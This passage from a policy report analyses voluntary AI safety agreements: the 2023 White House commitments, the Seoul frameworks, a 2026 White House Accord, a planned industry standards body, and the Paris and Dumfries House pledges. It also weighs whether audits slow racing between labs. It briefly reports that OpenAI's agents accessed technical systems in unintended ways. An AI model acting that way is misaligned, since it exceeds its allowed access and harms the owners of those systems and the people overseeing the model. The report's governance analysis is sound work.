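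| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who grades a member | The member | A visiting team |
| Who learns the grade | The trade association | Other members' chief executives |
| What a bad grade costs | An offer of help and some embarrassment | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possibly a visit from the regulator |
| Who can stop the work | Nobody in the programme | The regulator |

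Companies that grade themselves will rarely report breaches, so the earlier bond calculation implies that Responsible Care would have achieved little even with a large fine. INPO, by contrast, has both inspectors and penalties.

The evidence that INPO works is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not work. American nuclear plants became far more reliable after 1979, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules and plant owners gained experience, which could explain some of the improvement.

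AI developers resemble chemical companies more than nuclear utilities. When INPO began, most utilities were local monopolies that lost little by sharing their methods. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling but noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI developers do the same, but they could still copy the utilities' shared liability by forming a pool in which each member pays part of the damage any other member causes. That would give them a reason to watch each other, but a careless member would pay only part of the damage from its own accident. The pool would therefore have to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more, and it still could not compensate for a disaster that destroyed its members.

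### What happened to earlier AI pledges

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine others joined later. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on models' capabilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed, using a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, while the average was just over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

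These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. That is a reasonable way to score a public promise, since rivals and officials can rely only on what they can see. But the zeros don't show that eleven companies had poor security.

The next set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 explaining how they would identify severe risks and what they would do about them. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

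In that month, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve. The assessment came from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

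| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The benchmark is demanding, and one of its designers helped to write the assessment, so the low scores are less informative than the last column. That column shows that a company could score three times the median using only measures that a competitor has already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where improvement needs no scientific breakthrough. For example, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

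The Seoul commitments also came closer to limiting development than any later agreement. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it had set itself. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and without a clear threshold it is hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Even Anthropic, which scored highest, dropped its pledge to pause two months later.

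Several companies measure their risk against what competitors have already released. This could weaken the whole industry's standards without anyone breaking a rule. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the permitted risk can nearly double after seven releases.

The assessment covers companies' written frameworks, and their behavior may be better or worse. One incident suggests that breaking a commitment has few consequences. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and no penalty followed.

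Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own safety framework can now face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The sum is small for these companies, and the fine gives them a further reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

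On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord fits on one page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

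The government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set the first dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| What each company promised | Date | What the companies left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, with minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How much danger is too much |
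| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a training run |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | What the auditor can see and publish |
| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | First compliance review by 31 January 2027 | What happens if executives disagree with it |
| Regular meetings to set standards | None | Whether the standards will bind anyone |

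The accord's first clause covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under this clause, models also must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents did in July. But the clause doesn't define a dangerous level of capability or specify what a company must do when a model reaches one, so a company could monitor a model closely, release it anyway, and still comply.

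The second clause requires the internal team to make sure the company fixes any problems. This is more than most companies had promised before, given how many scored zero on internal audit. The team's members will still be employees of the company they are checking.

The third clause could add the most, depending on the contracts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it likes, and two clean reports may not be comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators by mid-November, so the deadline mostly affects the other four. The clause doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

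The board committee in the fourth clause will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 also suggests that a committee's formal powers may have little effect in a serious conflict.

The companies attached no penalties, but wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The White House's wording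 was softer, at least for the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene on time.

Existing law might impose a small penalty for disregarding voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that these commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might therefore hold the lack of an auditor against a developer after an accident. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, can also act against a company that misleads the public about its safety measures. Both threats give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but not to slow down.

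The Accord is in effect six separate promises. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". No company's duties depend on what another company does, and none can suspend its controls because a rival has broken its word. This prevents one breach from releasing the other companies from their controls, but it also leaves signatories with nothing to withhold from a company that cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, a developer that races alone still gets a payoff of 8, minus the cost of an audit.

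Because developers give up little by making these promises, signing is weak evidence that they would accept restraint. A developer that takes the danger lightly could sign for the same reasons as one that fears it. Two weeks before Nvidia signed, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

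### Would better audits slow the race?

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much of its compute goes into making models more capable. In the three-lab model described earlier, labs stop slowing down when another month of delay would remove 8.3 percent of hazard. None of the Accord's clauses changes that figure, because a lab that developed faster would still gain the same advantage in the contest for the prize.

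The audits could still make development safer. To see by how much, Gan supposes that they lead every lab to put more compute into safety research:

| Compute for safety research | Compute racing labs put into capability research | Risk of catastrophe if labs race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

In Gan's model, more safety research lowers the risk, but labs respond by racing faster because a safer lab gains less from each month of delay. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 percent increase in productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

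A drop from 75 to 54 percent would be a large achievement. In Gan's model, one lab acting alone achieves slightly less by almost halting its capability research. But the Accord doesn't ask any company to increase its safety spending, let alone multiply it by five.

The model probably overstates how much faster the labs would go. Its labs put 25 percent of their compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need revenue from customers, which the model leaves out, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

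Gan also doesn't mention that, in a stag hunt, an auditor could reassure developers by confirming that a rival had slowed down. But the Accord's auditors will check whether controls work, and they need not tell anyone else what they find. A company could pass every audit while developing at full speed. Gan's conclusion about the Accord therefore holds in either game, although it wouldn't hold for every system of audits.

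### A self-regulator without a regulator

Three of the signatories have been planning something stronger. In July, Hassabis called for an American organization, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Their plans reportedly covered standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

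The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. FINRA is a private organization funded by the firms it supervises, but it can fine them, and a firm it expels can no longer sell securities to the public. It has these powers because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

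The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but they went ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Standards Authority would therefore lack the federal backing that gives FINRA its power. A developer that left could go on training and selling models, so the heaviest penalty the body could impose by itself is the loss of membership. As of late September, nobody had said what enforcement powers it would have, and without any it would be closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA.

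Even a weak authority could correct one of the Accord's faults by certifying auditors and giving them a common test, which would make reports on different companies comparable. Incident reports would also help developers learn from each other's accidents, as the chemical companies apparently did. Members would have to make sure that smaller rivals could meet the standards. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

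### Paris and Dumfries House

In November 2026, Canada joined Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral. BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, follow common technical standards, give early warning of problems, and shut down systems that go wrong.

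The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the Accord. It could stop an accident from spreading, and early warnings could help other developers prevent the same kind of accident. But the promise applies only after something has gone wrong, so a company can keep it and still race its competitors. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The absence of Google and Meta matters more for an agreement between companies. Both had signed the White House Accord two months earlier, so they don't object to voluntary pledges in general. They may have disliked the independent testing, or not wanted to join a declaration that their own government had not signed.

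The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted the text over the next two months. The ten principles include keeping humans in control of AI, protecting the environment and making models "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind them. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to make its models honest by design.

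| Agreement | What the companies promise | Who checks | What a breach costs | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Testing, security and public reporting | Nobody named | Reputation | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A published framework, and no model whose risks exceed the company's limits | Mostly the company | Reputation, and a possible fine in California | Only if a company reaches limits it set itself |
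| White House Accord (2026) | Controls, audits and board oversight | An internal team, a chosen auditor and a board committee | Reputation, and possible claims under existing law | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Common tests, incident reports and certified auditors | The authority and its auditors | Undecided | None in the reported plan |
| Paris call (2026) | Testing, early warnings and shutdown of failing systems | Independent testers, in part | Unclear | None |
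| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Human control, safety and honesty | Nobody named | Unclear | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five of the completed agreements. This is some evidence of goodwill, but it also suggests that the agreements required little of them, since either company could sign all five and keep working at its own pace. Anthropic delayed its next model and OpenAI paused some of its training during the same autumn, but no agreement with a rival required either step.

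### What outsiders could measure next

The Accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December, so nobody knows yet whether the companies will meet them. Meeting them would be weak evidence of success, because a company can hire an auditor in a day. Stronger evidence would be an auditor that has no other business with the company and can publish without its permission. The strongest would be a company delaying or cancelling a release because of what an auditor found.

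It is also too early to judge the Standards Authority, since its powers are undecided. INPO was useful partly because it could turn to a regulator. If Congress passed a law on frontier AI, the authority could have a regulator to turn to as well, and the same inspections would then have more effect than they could now.

Even with more time, researchers could not easily repeat King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with hundreds of non-members, whereas nearly every leading American AI developer has signed the Accord. Their study also used emissions data that the law required from every plant. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how AI developers divide their compute between capability and safety research, how often their models break into other systems, or how long they use a model internally before releasing it.

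A common reporting rule would be a modest addition to the Accord, since the signatories already plan to meet regularly to set standards. They could agree to publish safety incidents in the same format, starting with the months before they signed. Outsiders could then see whether incidents became rarer, but with so few companies it would still be hard to tell whether the Accord was the reason.
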